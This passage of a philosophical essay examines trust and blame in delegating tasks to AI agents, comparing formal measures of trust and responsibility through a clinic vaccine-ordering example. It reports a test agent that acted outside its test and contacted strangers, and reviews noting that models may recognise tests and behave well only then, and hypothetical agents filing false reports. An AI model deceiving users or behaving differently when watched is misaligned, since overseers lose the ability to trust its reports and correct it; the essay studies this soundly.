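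The maintainer of the software project had no part in this delegation. In Wolf and colleagues' revised model, the maintainer was dealing with participants of an unknown kind and was right not to trust them. Coeckelbergh thinks we owe an explanation to people in the maintainer's position. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.

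## When is a person to blame for trusting an artificial agent?

AISI trusted alignment training to keep its test agents from deceiving strangers. Critics could fairly fault that trust itself, even if no agent had ever acted outside the test. Parents can likewise blame themselves for believing a babysitter's references without phoning to check them, even if the evening went well.

In 1877, the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that may need repairs. The owner talks himself out of his doubts by thinking of all the voyages the ship has survived and telling himself that it would be ungenerous to suspect its builders. He becomes sincerely confident that the ship is safe, but it sinks. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths because he had no right to be confident on the evidence he had. Clifford thought the owner would have been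 just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, though no one would have found out.

Blaming someone for trusting an agent mostly means blaming them for how they formed that trust, kept it and acted on it. One objection is that people can't choose whom to trust, and neither a bonus nor a reprimand could change whether Mara trusts her purchasing agent. But she can look at the agent's record, count the boxes in the fridge, or give the task to somebody else, just as the shipowner could have had the ship inspected. If the director made Mara use an agent she distrusted, she may still be to blame for supervising it badly, but not for trusting it.

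### The supervision that trust removes

According to Taddeo in *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly*, trust saves the trustor from having to do a task or supervise whoever does it. For Taddeo, delegation without supervision is the mark of trust. But Mara meets her own responsibility for the vaccine supply by supervising the agent. If she stops, she also loses some of the knowledge and control that blame usually requires, because she relies on checking to discover faults in time to act on them.

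Suppose Mara has an artificial agent order supplies. She stops counting the boxes in January, and the agent stops ordering in June. She can truthfully say in June that she didn't know, but it would be strange if that excused her. In 1983 the philosopher Holly Smith divided cases like this into a "benighting act", by which someone fails to learn what she should have known, and a later act that does harm because of her ignorance. Whether the ignorance excuses her depends on whether she was to blame for the benighting act. Trusting an agent enough to stop checking it can easily be a benighting act, so to judge blame we need to know when it is reasonable to stop checking.

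The law of negligence has a rough answer. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if she omits a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability P of the harm multiplied by the size L of the loss:

B < P × L

Suppose counting the boxes each week costs the clinic $6 of a nurse's time and would reveal any missing order early enough to prevent a shortage, which does $900 of harm. If the agent misses an order one week in 50, the count prevents an expected loss of $18, and Mara is negligent if she skips it. If the agent misses one week in 500, the expected loss is $1.80, and she can reasonably count less often.

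Good evidence can justify less supervision, which removes much of the conflict between trust and responsibility. Some remains because Mara learned the failure rate by counting failures, and once she stops, an update could change the rate without her knowing. She therefore has a reason to make occasional checks, especially after an update, even when the harm each check is likely to prevent doesn't justify the time it takes. The clinic also saves the nurse's time while patients bear most of the risk, but the formula counts minutes and missed vaccinations as if they affected the same person. Patients might reasonably want Mara to be more careful than the formula requires.

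What philosophers call epistemic vigilance, an alertness to signs that a source may be wrong, falls between checking and forgetting. *Caveat usor* ("let the user beware", 2023) discusses it together with trust understood as an unquestioning attitude. Mara might stop counting boxes but still notice that this month's invoice is unusually small. This takes her very little effort, but it won't help with an agent that writes convincing false reports.

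Checking each result may not be enough either. Taddeo's example is COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the software had wrongly rated 45% of the Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants. A judge who checked each score carefully could easily have missed this pattern, because it is visible only across many cases. The officials who adopted the software were better placed to look for it. Taddeo worries about a habit of "trust and forget", in which people remember a technology only when it goes badly wrong. She thinks warning messages are not enough, and wants rules on transparency, human oversight and liability.

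### Justified trust, bad trust and luck

We can now compare four versions of Mara's week. As before, her trust is "justified" if her evidence supports it.

| | The fridge is full | The fridge is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Her trust is justified** | After two accurate years, Mara counts the boxes once a month, and the agent orders on time. | The record and the counts are the same, but the maker has installed a faulty update and told nobody. |
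| **Her trust is unjustified** | The agent has twice reported orders it never placed. Mara still doesn't check, and it does so again, but the supplier sends a spare crate by mistake. | Everything is the same, except that no crate comes. |

If Mara's trust was justified, she is not to blame, whether the fridge is full or empty. If the maker was careful too, an empty fridge might leave a responsibility gap. Still, we would think less of Mara if she said the shortage had nothing to do with her. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any bystander, and Williams thought there would be something wrong with him if he didn't. He called this feeling "agent-regret". It can be appropriate even when a person is not at fault, and it gives Mara a reason to telephone the patients herself.

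The two unjustified cases are harder to compare. Mara had the same evidence in both and neglected the same check, and she had no influence over the supplier's mistake. If we can blame people only for what they control, she should be equally blameworthy whether or not the crate came. Yet most of us would be angrier with her if patients went without vaccine. Thomas Nagel called this problem "moral luck". In his example, a driver who neglected his brakes will blame himself far more if a child happens to run into the road.

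Michael Zimmerman's solution is to separate how much someone is to blame from how many things she is to blame *for*. If no crate comes, Mara is to blame for trusting the agent and for the shortage. If one does come, she is to blame only for trusting the agent, but she is no less blameworthy as a person. This seems right for delegation, because otherwise a manager who neglects a hundred agents and is lucky with all of them would be less to blame than one who neglects a single agent and is unlucky. The outcome still affects what Mara owes, since people who were vaccinated on time don't need an apology.

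Some people will find this too lenient on the unlucky Mara, or too harsh on the lucky one. The law partly supports their view, since it often punishes careless drivers more severely if somebody dies. There can be practical reasons for that, such as the difficulty of finding careless people who have done no damage. They are easier to find when the work is delegated to an artificial agent, because a log may show that nobody opened the stock report for six months. If an employer checks the log only after a shortage, chance determines which careless managers it corrects.

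A person who trusts an agent without justification is to blame for a bad outcome only if it results from the kind of failure that made the trust careless. Suppose Mara never checks the unreliable agent that orders her food. This week it orders correctly, but a flood closes the road and her fridge is empty. She was wrong to trust the agent, but she is not to blame for the shortage, because checking would have made no difference.

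### Trusting too little

Doubt is not always the safe choice, though Clifford's example may suggest that it is. Suppose a nurse orders the vaccine by hand, and the clinic runs out about six times a year. A well-tested agent would cut this to once. Mara has seen the results but refuses to use the agent because she dislikes software buying medicine. Because she trusts it too little, patients miss vaccinations in about five more weeks of the year than they otherwise would. Refusing a better delegate can be negligent for the same reason that skipping an easy check can be.

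She could also accept the agent and supervise it so closely that the nurse has no time for patients. Taddeo makes a similar point about whole societies. If nobody trusted doctors, teachers or drivers, people would spend much of their time watching each other work and neglect their own tasks.

Too much suspicion can also insult a person, and a deputy whose head teacher checks every line of the timetable may reasonably feel wronged. Unless machines have feelings that we don't know about, Mara's distrust of the agent can wrong only the patients and the nurse, which makes it easier to justify. The length of shortages matters as well as their average number. A nurse who forgets an order usually notices the empty shelf, while the agent might report that it is full, so Mara could prefer six short gaps in supply to one that lasts a month. But she would have to defend this preference with a better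 reason than habit.

In practice, people mainly ask for reasons from those who do something unusual. Where ordering by hand is normal, nobody asks Mara to justify the six shortages, but where using an agent is normal, she would be under pressure to justify ordering by hand. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with people about AI systems at work. A recruiting director said that once the system had made a recommendation, choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending." Whether someone's trust is justified depends on the evidence, not on what is customary.

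### Evidence of competence and of alignment

In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) distinguish competence trust from alignment trust. Competence trust is the belief that an assistant can do what it is supposed to do, and alignment trust is the belief that it will act in line with the user's interests and values rather than, say, those of the company that made it.

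Two years of a full fridge give Mara good evidence that the agent is competent, but much less evidence that it is aligned. If the maker had tuned the agent to favour a supplier that paid the maker commission, the fridge would have been just as full, and the clinic would have overpaid for every dose. To detect this, Mara would need to look at cases where her interests and the maker's diverge, for example by checking whether the agent chose a cheaper approved supplier when one was available.

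A friendly manner is no evidence of alignment, though it often produces alignment trust. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, discuss users who know an assistant is a machine but still form an emotional bond with it and trust it as a result. Developers may encourage such bonds to make their products more appealing. If they do, they share the blame for the resulting misplaced trust.

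Few users could gather the evidence they need to judge by themselves whether to trust an assistant, so Manzini and colleagues look for it in the assistant's design, the practices of the organisation behind it, and third-party checks. Mara can't inspect a model's training, but she can ask whether an independent body has examined the developer's claims.

Such examinations show that even specialists find it hard to establish that a model is aligned. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. It disagreed mainly about the tests of the model's alignment. A model that can detect that it is being tested may behave well only during tests, so good results may be weak evidence of alignment.

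That August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered newer models, including Mythos 5. Among other risks, it assessed whether misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers didn't intend, might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk low, arguing that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. One limitation it listed was that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

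In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

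Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions. In late 2026, this was the kind of third-party evidence about alignment available for one of the most closely examined developers. The difficulty extends beyond Anthropic. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but she thinks it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them.

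An overpriced vaccine order is much less serious than a catastrophe, and Mara could have good reason to trust her agent with the ordering even if nobody can rule out that a model like it would do something terrible elsewhere. But part of METR's reasoning applies to her. If we are safe from an agent mainly because it isn't very capable, evidence that it has become more capable makes its alignment matter more. If the agent has a good record, Mara might be tempted to give it a larger budget and a free choice of supplier, which is when poor alignment would harm her most.

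We can't blame her for lacking evidence that nobody has, but we can blame her for delegating as if she had it. She can limit the agent to approved suppliers, cap its spending, and have the nurse count the boxes instead of relying on the agent's stock report. She then needs much less alignment trust, and most of the trust she still needs is competence trust, which her evidence supports.

### Blamed for an agent she couldn't stop

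So far Mara has been free to choose her agent, supervise it and switch it off. Suppose instead that the director installs it, gives it control of ordering in ten clinics, and names Mara its "accountable owner". She sees hundreds of orders a day but can't see how the agent decides on them, and only head office can stop it. When a fridge runs empty, everyone turns to her.

Mara has become a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which the blame falls on the nearest human operator, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In one of these, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open, but an indicator light in the control room had gone out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only that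 the system had sent the signal to close it. Many people nevertheless blamed the accident on human error. Mara would be in a similar position if her screen showed "order placed" whenever the agent had *tried* to place an order.

Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 American workers, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management, and found a milder version among the bank staff. The doctors used AI systems as assistants and made the final decisions themselves. In the banks, software approved or refused loans, and the staff had to explain its decisions to customers. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," one banker said. A loan officer had seen two people in very similar situations get opposite answers and could do little more than apologize to the one who was refused. Two branch managers thought the software had missed something important in bankruptcies caused by medical-insurance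 events or natural disasters, but it gave them few ways to record an exception.

Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which the worker still has to answer for a decision that the system now makes. Sixteen interviews can't show how common it is, and some of the systems were simpler than today's agents. But SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes similar findings from a field study that Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić carried out over several years in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. Organisations in that study also expected workers to defend decisions made by AI.

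Some advice about AI agents could make this worse. SmarterArticles also reports on a panel of 29 experts assembled by *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group, most of whom agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. The organisers recommended that companies "name a human accountable for every decision" and hold developers and deployers responsible. SmarterArticles observes that naming a person is much easier than dividing responsibility among several organisations. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, add that companies which advertise a system as autonomous often depend on junior staff to correct it out of sight. Calling the system autonomous hides the work of these staff and the decisions of its designers, and the staff may still be liable when it fails.

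A defender of the director could reply that Mara accepted the role, and that people become responsible for things by agreeing to be. A new captain, for example, answers for a ship she didn't build and a crew she didn't hire. In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a sufficiently senior person could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous military robot does, even if that person had no other connection to the harm. Somebody would then always be responsible, and the prestige of the post would compensate for the risk.

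The reply is right about some kinds of responsibility. By accepting the role, Mara can take on the task of watching the agent and a duty to explain what happened and help put it right. It is much less plausible that she can make herself *blameworthy* by agreement. If a man promises to take the punishment for whatever his brother does, and the brother robs a shop, the man may have to keep his promise, but he isn't to blame for the robbery. But if Mara knew she couldn't supervise hundreds of orders a day and took the job anyway for the higher pay, she is at fault for accepting it, much as a surgeon would be for agreeing to an operation she wasn't trained to do.

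Mara's agreement also has to be free and informed. Champagne and Tonkens have in mind a high-ranking volunteer who knows what the post involves. Lee and colleagues observe that workers' roles often emerged only after the software arrived, so a banker who once decided on loans may never have agreed to defend a program's decisions. If Mara's only alternative was to resign, or if the director told her that the agent hardly ever failed, her acceptance counts for little. The director chose to put her in the post without the power to stop the agent, and should have to justify that choice to her as well as to the patients.

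## Can trust and responsibility be measured, and do the measures agree?

The clinic's director may want figures for how far Mara should trust the purchasing agent and how much she is to blame if the fridge is empty. Researchers have proposed ways of calculating both. To compare them, suppose the agent has placed 200 orders, of which 190 (95%) arrived in time and 10 led to a shortage. When Mara ordered by hand, 92% of her orders arrived in time. On one measure of trust, she is right to leave the ordering to the agent, but on one measure of blame, she is still slightly blameworthy for not checking its orders.

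### Trust as a record

In *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, Taddeo (2010) sets out to measure trust between programs, such as those that buy and sell on an online market. She assumes that the programs have no feelings and always choose the option that best serves their goals, which makes their trust easier to analyse than human trust. Before trusting program B, program A calculates B's trustworthiness as the proportion of B's actions towards a similar goal that succeeded.

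A then compares the result with a threshold. The threshold must be higher than what A could achieve alone, since A would gain nothing by delegating to something worse. Taddeo also sets it above the average for all the agents in the system. If Mara reasoned this way, she would give her agent a score of 190/200, or 0.95, and herself 0.92. If the other agents she could buy average 0.90, a threshold of 0.93 meets both requirements, and her agent passes.

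The comparison with the average has an odd result for software, which people often use in identical copies. If every available agent were a copy of the same program and had the same success rate, none would be above average. By this standard, nobody could trust any of them, whether they succeeded in 95% of their orders or 99.9%.

A can trust B without having dealt with it before if others have shared B's record, as customers do when they rate sellers on websites. But if B has no record, A can't trust it. Taddeo compares two programs in this position to Robinson Crusoe and Friday, who have to deal with each other for a while before trust can develop.

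Taddeo calls trust a second-order property because it belongs to a relation between two agents, A and B, rather than being a relation itself. The relation must serve one of A's goals. For example, A can buy a good g from B, which she writes as P(A, B, g), with or without trust. If A chose B for its trustworthiness, A saves the effort of doing or supervising the work. Trust is this effort-saving property of the purchase, written T(P(A, B, g)).

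She argues that if we wrote T(A, B) instead, A would have to trust B with everything, so trusting a seller on eBay would mean trusting him to be a good astronaut. That is a good reason to mention the task, but "A trusts B to do X" also mentions it.

Taddeo also turns the saved effort into a number. Let x be the share of its resources, from 0 to 1, that A spends on supervising or replacing B. The level of trust is then

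y = (1 − 2x)³

If A spends no resources on supervision, the level of trust is 1. If A spends half its resources, the level is 0, and if it spends everything, the level is −1, or complete distrust. If Mara used a fifth of her resources to check the agent, her level of trust would be 0.6³, or about 0.22. Taddeo uses a power to allow for other influences, such as urgency, and accepts odd powers other than the cube. A bigger problem is that the formula treats all supervision as a lack of trust. If the law required Mara to check every order, she would get a low score even if she had never doubted the agent.

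### Trust as a set of beliefs

A success rate leaves out why the failures happened. Castelfranchi and Falcone instead calculate trust from what the trustor believes about the trustee. Their *Principles of trust for MAS* (1998) proposed a "degree of trust" as the basis for a rational decision to delegate, and their *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000) gives this formula:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

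Each term is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the trustor holds one of three beliefs: that circumstances will let the trustee do the task, that the trustee is able to do it, and that the trustee will do it. The last term, willingness, is the product of the strengths of two other beliefs, that the trustee intends to do the task and that it will persist. These beliefs are close to those in the logical definition of trust, which doesn't assign them numbers.

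Suppose Mara puts opportunity at 0.98, because the supplier occasionally runs out, and ability at 0.99. She puts intention and persistence at 0.99 each, so willingness is about 0.98. Her degree of trust is then 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.95, the same as the agent's record.

Mara could have reached 0.95 in other ways. The agent might be nearly perfect but depend on an unreliable supplier, in which case she should look for a second supplier. Or the supplier might be nearly perfect while the agent sometimes abandons an order halfway, in which case she should look for a better agent. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that a trustor might reasonably delegate in one of these cases and not in the other, even though the overall risk is the same.

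Castelfranchi and Falcone were replying to the economist Oliver Williamson, who thought that talk of trust in business adds nothing to talk of probability and risk. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from her brother's school. The father asks his son what the boy is like, rather than how probable it is that the boy will attack her. He needs information from which to judge the risk, and he knows that the boy's character matters and the colour of his car doesn't. The reply is persuasive about how people estimate the probability. Williamson could still say that once they have an estimate, their decision depends only on that estimate. That answer would fail if people treat equal risks differently.

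The multiplication is harder to defend because it requires the beliefs to be independent. Castelfranchi and Falcone say they assume this, but they also point out that a capable trustee can create its own opportunities. If Mara's agent is good at finding another approved supplier when the first runs out, her belief in its ability should raise her estimate of its opportunities. The product is then wrong unless she has already allowed for this.

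To decide whether to delegate, Mara has to weigh her expected gain if the agent succeeds against her expected loss if it fails. Suppose ordering by hand takes $60 of staff time. The agent saves that time when it succeeds. When it fails, staff spend the time sorting out the problem, and the shortage does $900 of harm. Her expected gain from each order is 0.95 × $60 = $57, and her expected loss is 0.05 × $900 = $45. The expected net gain is $12, so she should delegate. Ordering by hand would save no time and have an expected loss of 0.08 × $900 = $72.

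Castelfranchi and Falcone also allow for a limit on acceptable damage, which applies regardless of how likely the damage is or how large the possible gain. A clinic with the region's only rabies vaccine might refuse to let any program order its doses, however rarely the program failed, because a patient could die if a single dose were missing.

### Responsibility as closeness to making a difference

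Suppose someone wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter made a difference, since the candidate would have won 10–1 without them. Yet it would be strange to say that none of the voters was responsible for the victory. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore ask how much else would have had to change before a voter's choice did make a difference. If k is the smallest number of such changes, the voter's degree of responsibility is

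1/(k + 1)

In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides, making the result 6–5, before any one voter could change the result alone. So k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, k is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0, because they didn't cause the victory.

We can apply this to the twenty clinics whose early orders emptied the regional warehouse. Suppose the warehouse could have handled fifteen early orders but not sixteen. Four other clinics would have to wait before any one clinic's order determined whether the warehouse ran out, so each clinic has a degree of responsibility of 1/5.

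These degrees aren't shares of a fixed total. In the 6–5 election, each of the six people who voted for the winner has a degree of 1. Halpern writes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that the measure "does not act like probability at all". This fits the rule that shared responsibility isn't a zero-sum game.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) does divide a fixed total. For each harm, everyone involved in deploying an AI agent gets a weight between 0 and 1, based on how much they contributed and what they could reasonably have foreseen. Institutions get whatever is left. If the maker of Mara's agent had a weight of 0.5 and Mara had 0.2, institutions would get the remaining 0.3. The weights always add up to 1, so this scheme never leaves a responsibility gap. That would be convenient for deciding who pays, but it is less convincing for blame, because institutions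 would get most of the responsibility for a harm that nobody could have foreseen, even if they had done nothing wrong.

Chockler and Halpern use "blame" for a different quantity, which takes account of what people know. For example, in a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. After they fire, the one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0. But before firing, each had a one in ten chance of being the killer, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

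If Mara's agent misses an order that a check would have caught, k is 0 for both Mara and the agent, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the shortage. The degree is the same whether the check would have taken a minute or a month, so it can't show whether Mara should have checked.

### How much is Mara to blame?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, take both the available alternatives and their costs into account. To find how blameworthy someone is for a harm, we compare what she did with something else she could have done:

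blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

Here δ is how much the alternative would have lowered the chance of the harm, or 0 if it wouldn't have. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost her, or 0 if it would have cost no more. N is a number larger than the cost of any option, and the larger it is, the less the extra cost excuses her. We repeat the calculation for every alternative and keep the highest result.

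The discount is for cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom was certain to die if Bob did nothing and certain to live if Bob sacrificed himself, so δ is 1, its maximum. But we don't usually blame people for refusing to die for someone else.

Mara leaves the agent unchecked, with a 0.05 chance of a shortage. She could phone the supplier to confirm each order, which would lower the chance to 0.01 and cost $20. She could also have a nurse repeat each call, or go back to ordering by hand. With N set at 100, the results are:

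| What Mara could do instead | Chance of a shortage | Extra cost per order | Blameworthiness compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order by hand | 0.08 | $60 | 0 |
| Keep the agent and confirm each order | 0.01 | $20 | 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032 |
| Keep the agent and confirm each order twice | 0.005 | $50 | 0.045 × 0.5 = 0.0225 |

Her blameworthiness, 0.032, is the highest of these. Confirming each order twice would be even safer, but the extra cost largely excuses her from doing it.

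The exact figure depends on N, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave to whoever builds the model. N has to be more than 60 here, and any such value gives a result between about 0.027 and 0.045, so she bears some blame whichever value is chosen.

Mara's score also stays at 0.032 whether the fridge is full or empty, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness by the chances before the person acts. We would expect this from Zimmerman's answer to moral luck. Being badly informed doesn't lower her score either. For someone who drives after several bottles of beer, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner wouldn't use the driver's own low estimate of the chance of an accident. If Mara has never looked at the agent's record and assumes that the agent hardly ever fails, we should still use 0.05.

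### Why the measures disagree

Taddeo's threshold compares the agent with Mara, and the agent scores higher (0.95 to 0.92), so it should place the orders. Mara's blameworthiness depends instead on how her actions compare with the best precaution open to her. She could have kept the agent and confirmed its orders, which succeeds 99% of the time. She can therefore be right to prefer the agent to herself and still be open to criticism for not checking it.

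The reverse can also happen. Suppose the agent succeeds only 90% of the time, but the director has forbidden ordering by hand, and only head office can see or stop an order. The agent fails Taddeo's test, but Mara's blameworthiness is 0 because nothing she can do would lower the chance of a shortage.

The disagreement depends on which alternatives we consider, and some measures of responsibility use the same alternative as Taddeo. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) adapt Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula to decisions that a person and an AI system make together, and compare the joint system with a person working alone. By this measure, Mara's blameworthiness is 0 because she would have done worse by herself.

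Qi and colleagues tried the method on 5,863 chest X-rays, some of which showed pneumonia. One neural network made the diagnosis when its confidence was high and otherwise passed the X-ray to a stronger network, which stood in for a doctor. The joint system scored 0.831 on a standard measure of accuracy, while the stronger network alone scored 0.896. They count the difference as the blameworthiness of using the joint system.

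Qi and colleagues then assigned responsibility for each error. They held the AI and the designer of its system for flagging doubtful cases responsible for the 73 errors that the doctor alone would have avoided. The doctor would have made the other 85 errors anyway. The AI had passed on two of those cases, and they held the doctor responsible for these. They assigned the remaining 83 to the AI and the designer, even though passing those cases on would not have prevented the errors, because they think the AI should always consider whether asking a person might help. That standard is sensible for a medical system, but it is a judgment about how the system ought to behave and doesn't follow from the causal comparison.

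We could also bring the measures closer together by including other ways of delegating in the trust calculation, as Castelfranchi and Falcone say their full calculation must. If Mara confirms each order, she gains 0.99 × $60, loses 0.01 × $900 and pays $20 for the call. This leaves her about $30 ahead per order on average, compared with $12 without the call. So a trustor who considered every option would make the call, which would also remove most of her blameworthiness.

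Yet this wouldn't make the measures agree in every case. If the call cost $50, Mara would be less than a dollar ahead if she made it and still $12 ahead if she didn't, so she should leave the agent unchecked. She wouldn't be negligent under Learned Hand's rule either, since the call would prevent only $36 of expected harm. But her blameworthiness would be at least 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. Almost anyone who skips an affordable precaution gets a score above 0, even if they made the best choice available. It seems better to treat a small score as a reason to ask Mara for an explanation than as proof that she did wrong.

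Other researchers have a much stricter standard for responsibility. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a definition from recent work in AI, under which someone is responsible for an outcome only if she had a strategy that was guaranteed to prevent it, whatever anyone else did. Mara had no such strategy, because even confirmed orders fail 1% of the time. On this definition she isn't responsible for the shortage, and perhaps nobody is. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses the same terms to define a responsibility gap as the cases where people's choices break a rule and none of them is responsible for breaking it. But requiring a guarantee is too strict, because it would excuse anyone who skipped a precaution that works 99% of the time.

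*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses probabilities instead and considers what each party was able to do. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, both following a strategy under which a car sometimes doesn't brake. If they collide, the car that could have completely avoided the collision bears more responsibility. Likewise, head office would bear more responsibility than Mara if it could stop the agent and she couldn't, even if neither acted.

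### What a success rate leaves out

A score of 0.95 can rest on very different amounts of evidence. An agent that has succeeded 19 times out of 20 has the same score as one that has succeeded 190 times out of 200. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.76 to 0.99 for the first agent and from about 0.91 to 0.97 for the second, so even Mara can't be quite sure that her agent does better than her own 0.92.

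The score also counts every failure equally. An order placed a day late and an order the agent only pretended to place each take away one success, although the second gives Mara much more reason to doubt the agent's reports. For Buechner, even a perfect record is not enough for trust, because the trustee must also know that the task is its responsibility.

A record may also fail to carry over to new conditions. In *Contextual Trust*, Kearns (2022) describes lending his car to a friend who had earned his driving licence in a quiet suburb. In San Francisco, the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street and nearly hit oncoming traffic. Kearns still trusts him to drive near home. He concludes that we should ask whether A trusts B to do X in context C. Taddeo could reply that driving in a city is a different task with its own record. But somebody would then have to decide which past actions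 are similar enough to count, without help from the formula.

Suppose 12 of the agent's 200 orders fell in weeks with a public holiday, when the supplier closes early, and all ten failures were among these. The agent succeeded on all 188 orders in ordinary weeks but on only two of the 12 in holiday weeks. The average of 0.95 understates its success rate in ordinary weeks and greatly overstates it in holiday weeks.

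Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that trusting an AI model to be correct depends less on its overall performance than on being able to tell which cases it gets right. They imagine a model that chooses between two answers and is right only half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation shows that the model does well on certain kinds of cases, a user may have good reason to trust it on those.

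Once Mara notices the holiday pattern, she has more reason to leave the agent alone in ordinary weeks but less excuse for doing nothing in holiday weeks. She needs to call to confirm only 12 of the 200 orders, which costs $240, or an average of $1.20 across all 200. If these calls catch as many failures as before, they lower the overall chance of a shortage from 0.05 to 0.01. Her blameworthiness for not making them is 0.04 × 0.988, or nearly 0.04, because the calls now cost so little.

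### What causal measures leave out

Chockler and Halpern say that their measure omits intentions and alternative actions, and that answering moral questions requires considering both. In the 11–0 election, their measure assigns a voter who took a bribe the same degree of responsibility as one who studied the candidates for weeks.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness accounts for alternatives but not intentions. Mara would still score 0.032 if she had skipped the checks to make the director look incompetent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately, as another component of moral responsibility alongside causation and blameworthiness, so the omission is a problem only for someone who treats the score as a final judgment of responsibility. The formula also has no term for the severity of the harm. Mara would get the same score for a shortage of printer paper,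 unless whoever built the model chose a different N for that case.

Any causal measure also depends on what the model includes. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. In a model that records only who threw, both children are causes of the broken bottle. If we add whose rock hit it, Billy is no longer a cause, and his degree of responsibility falls to 0. Similarly, Mara would have no responsibility in a model of the clinic that includes the agent and the supplier but not her checks.

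Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives a stranger result when the harm was certain to happen anyway. Suppose two assassins shoot someone at the same moment, each sure that the other would fire. Neither raised the chance of the victim's death, so under the formula neither is blameworthy for it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner similarly accept that if the army is certain to install a candidate whatever the voters do, someone who votes for him has a blameworthiness of 0 for his victory, though they doubt that anyone could be so certain.

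In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) finds it unacceptable that nobody should be responsible in cases like that of the assassins. He argues that someone who can't make a harm less likely should at least avoid causing it, if she can do so without making it more likely. He defines a person's degree of responsibility as the amount by which she raised the chance of the harm, plus a weight α times the amount by which she raised the chance of being its cause. If α is 0.5, each assassin scores 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The formula correctly counts both as responsible, but it doesn't settle how responsible they are, because Beckers gives no particular value for α. He also treats responsibility as weaker than blame, which would require further judgments about harms and costs.

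Each of the twenty clinic managers could also use the assassins' excuse and say that the other nineteen would have emptied the warehouse anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the same problem using the example of fishermen who fish until the stocks collapse. Their suggestion is to first judge the group as if it were a single agent. Together the fishermen could easily have prevented the collapse, so the group's blameworthiness is close to 1. Chockler and Halpern's measure might then help divide the blame among the members, though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the details to further research.

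Perhaps the most worrying results for delegation come from measures of how much a person contributes to what an automated system does. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, used information theory to calculate a person's share of causal responsibility, and applied the model to autonomous weapons. They found that the share is often low even when the person has major functions in the system. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, added measures for events that have already happened. One estimates people's average contribution to past outcomes, beyond what the system contributed. Like a success rate, it assumes the system's behaviour follows a steady pattern over time.

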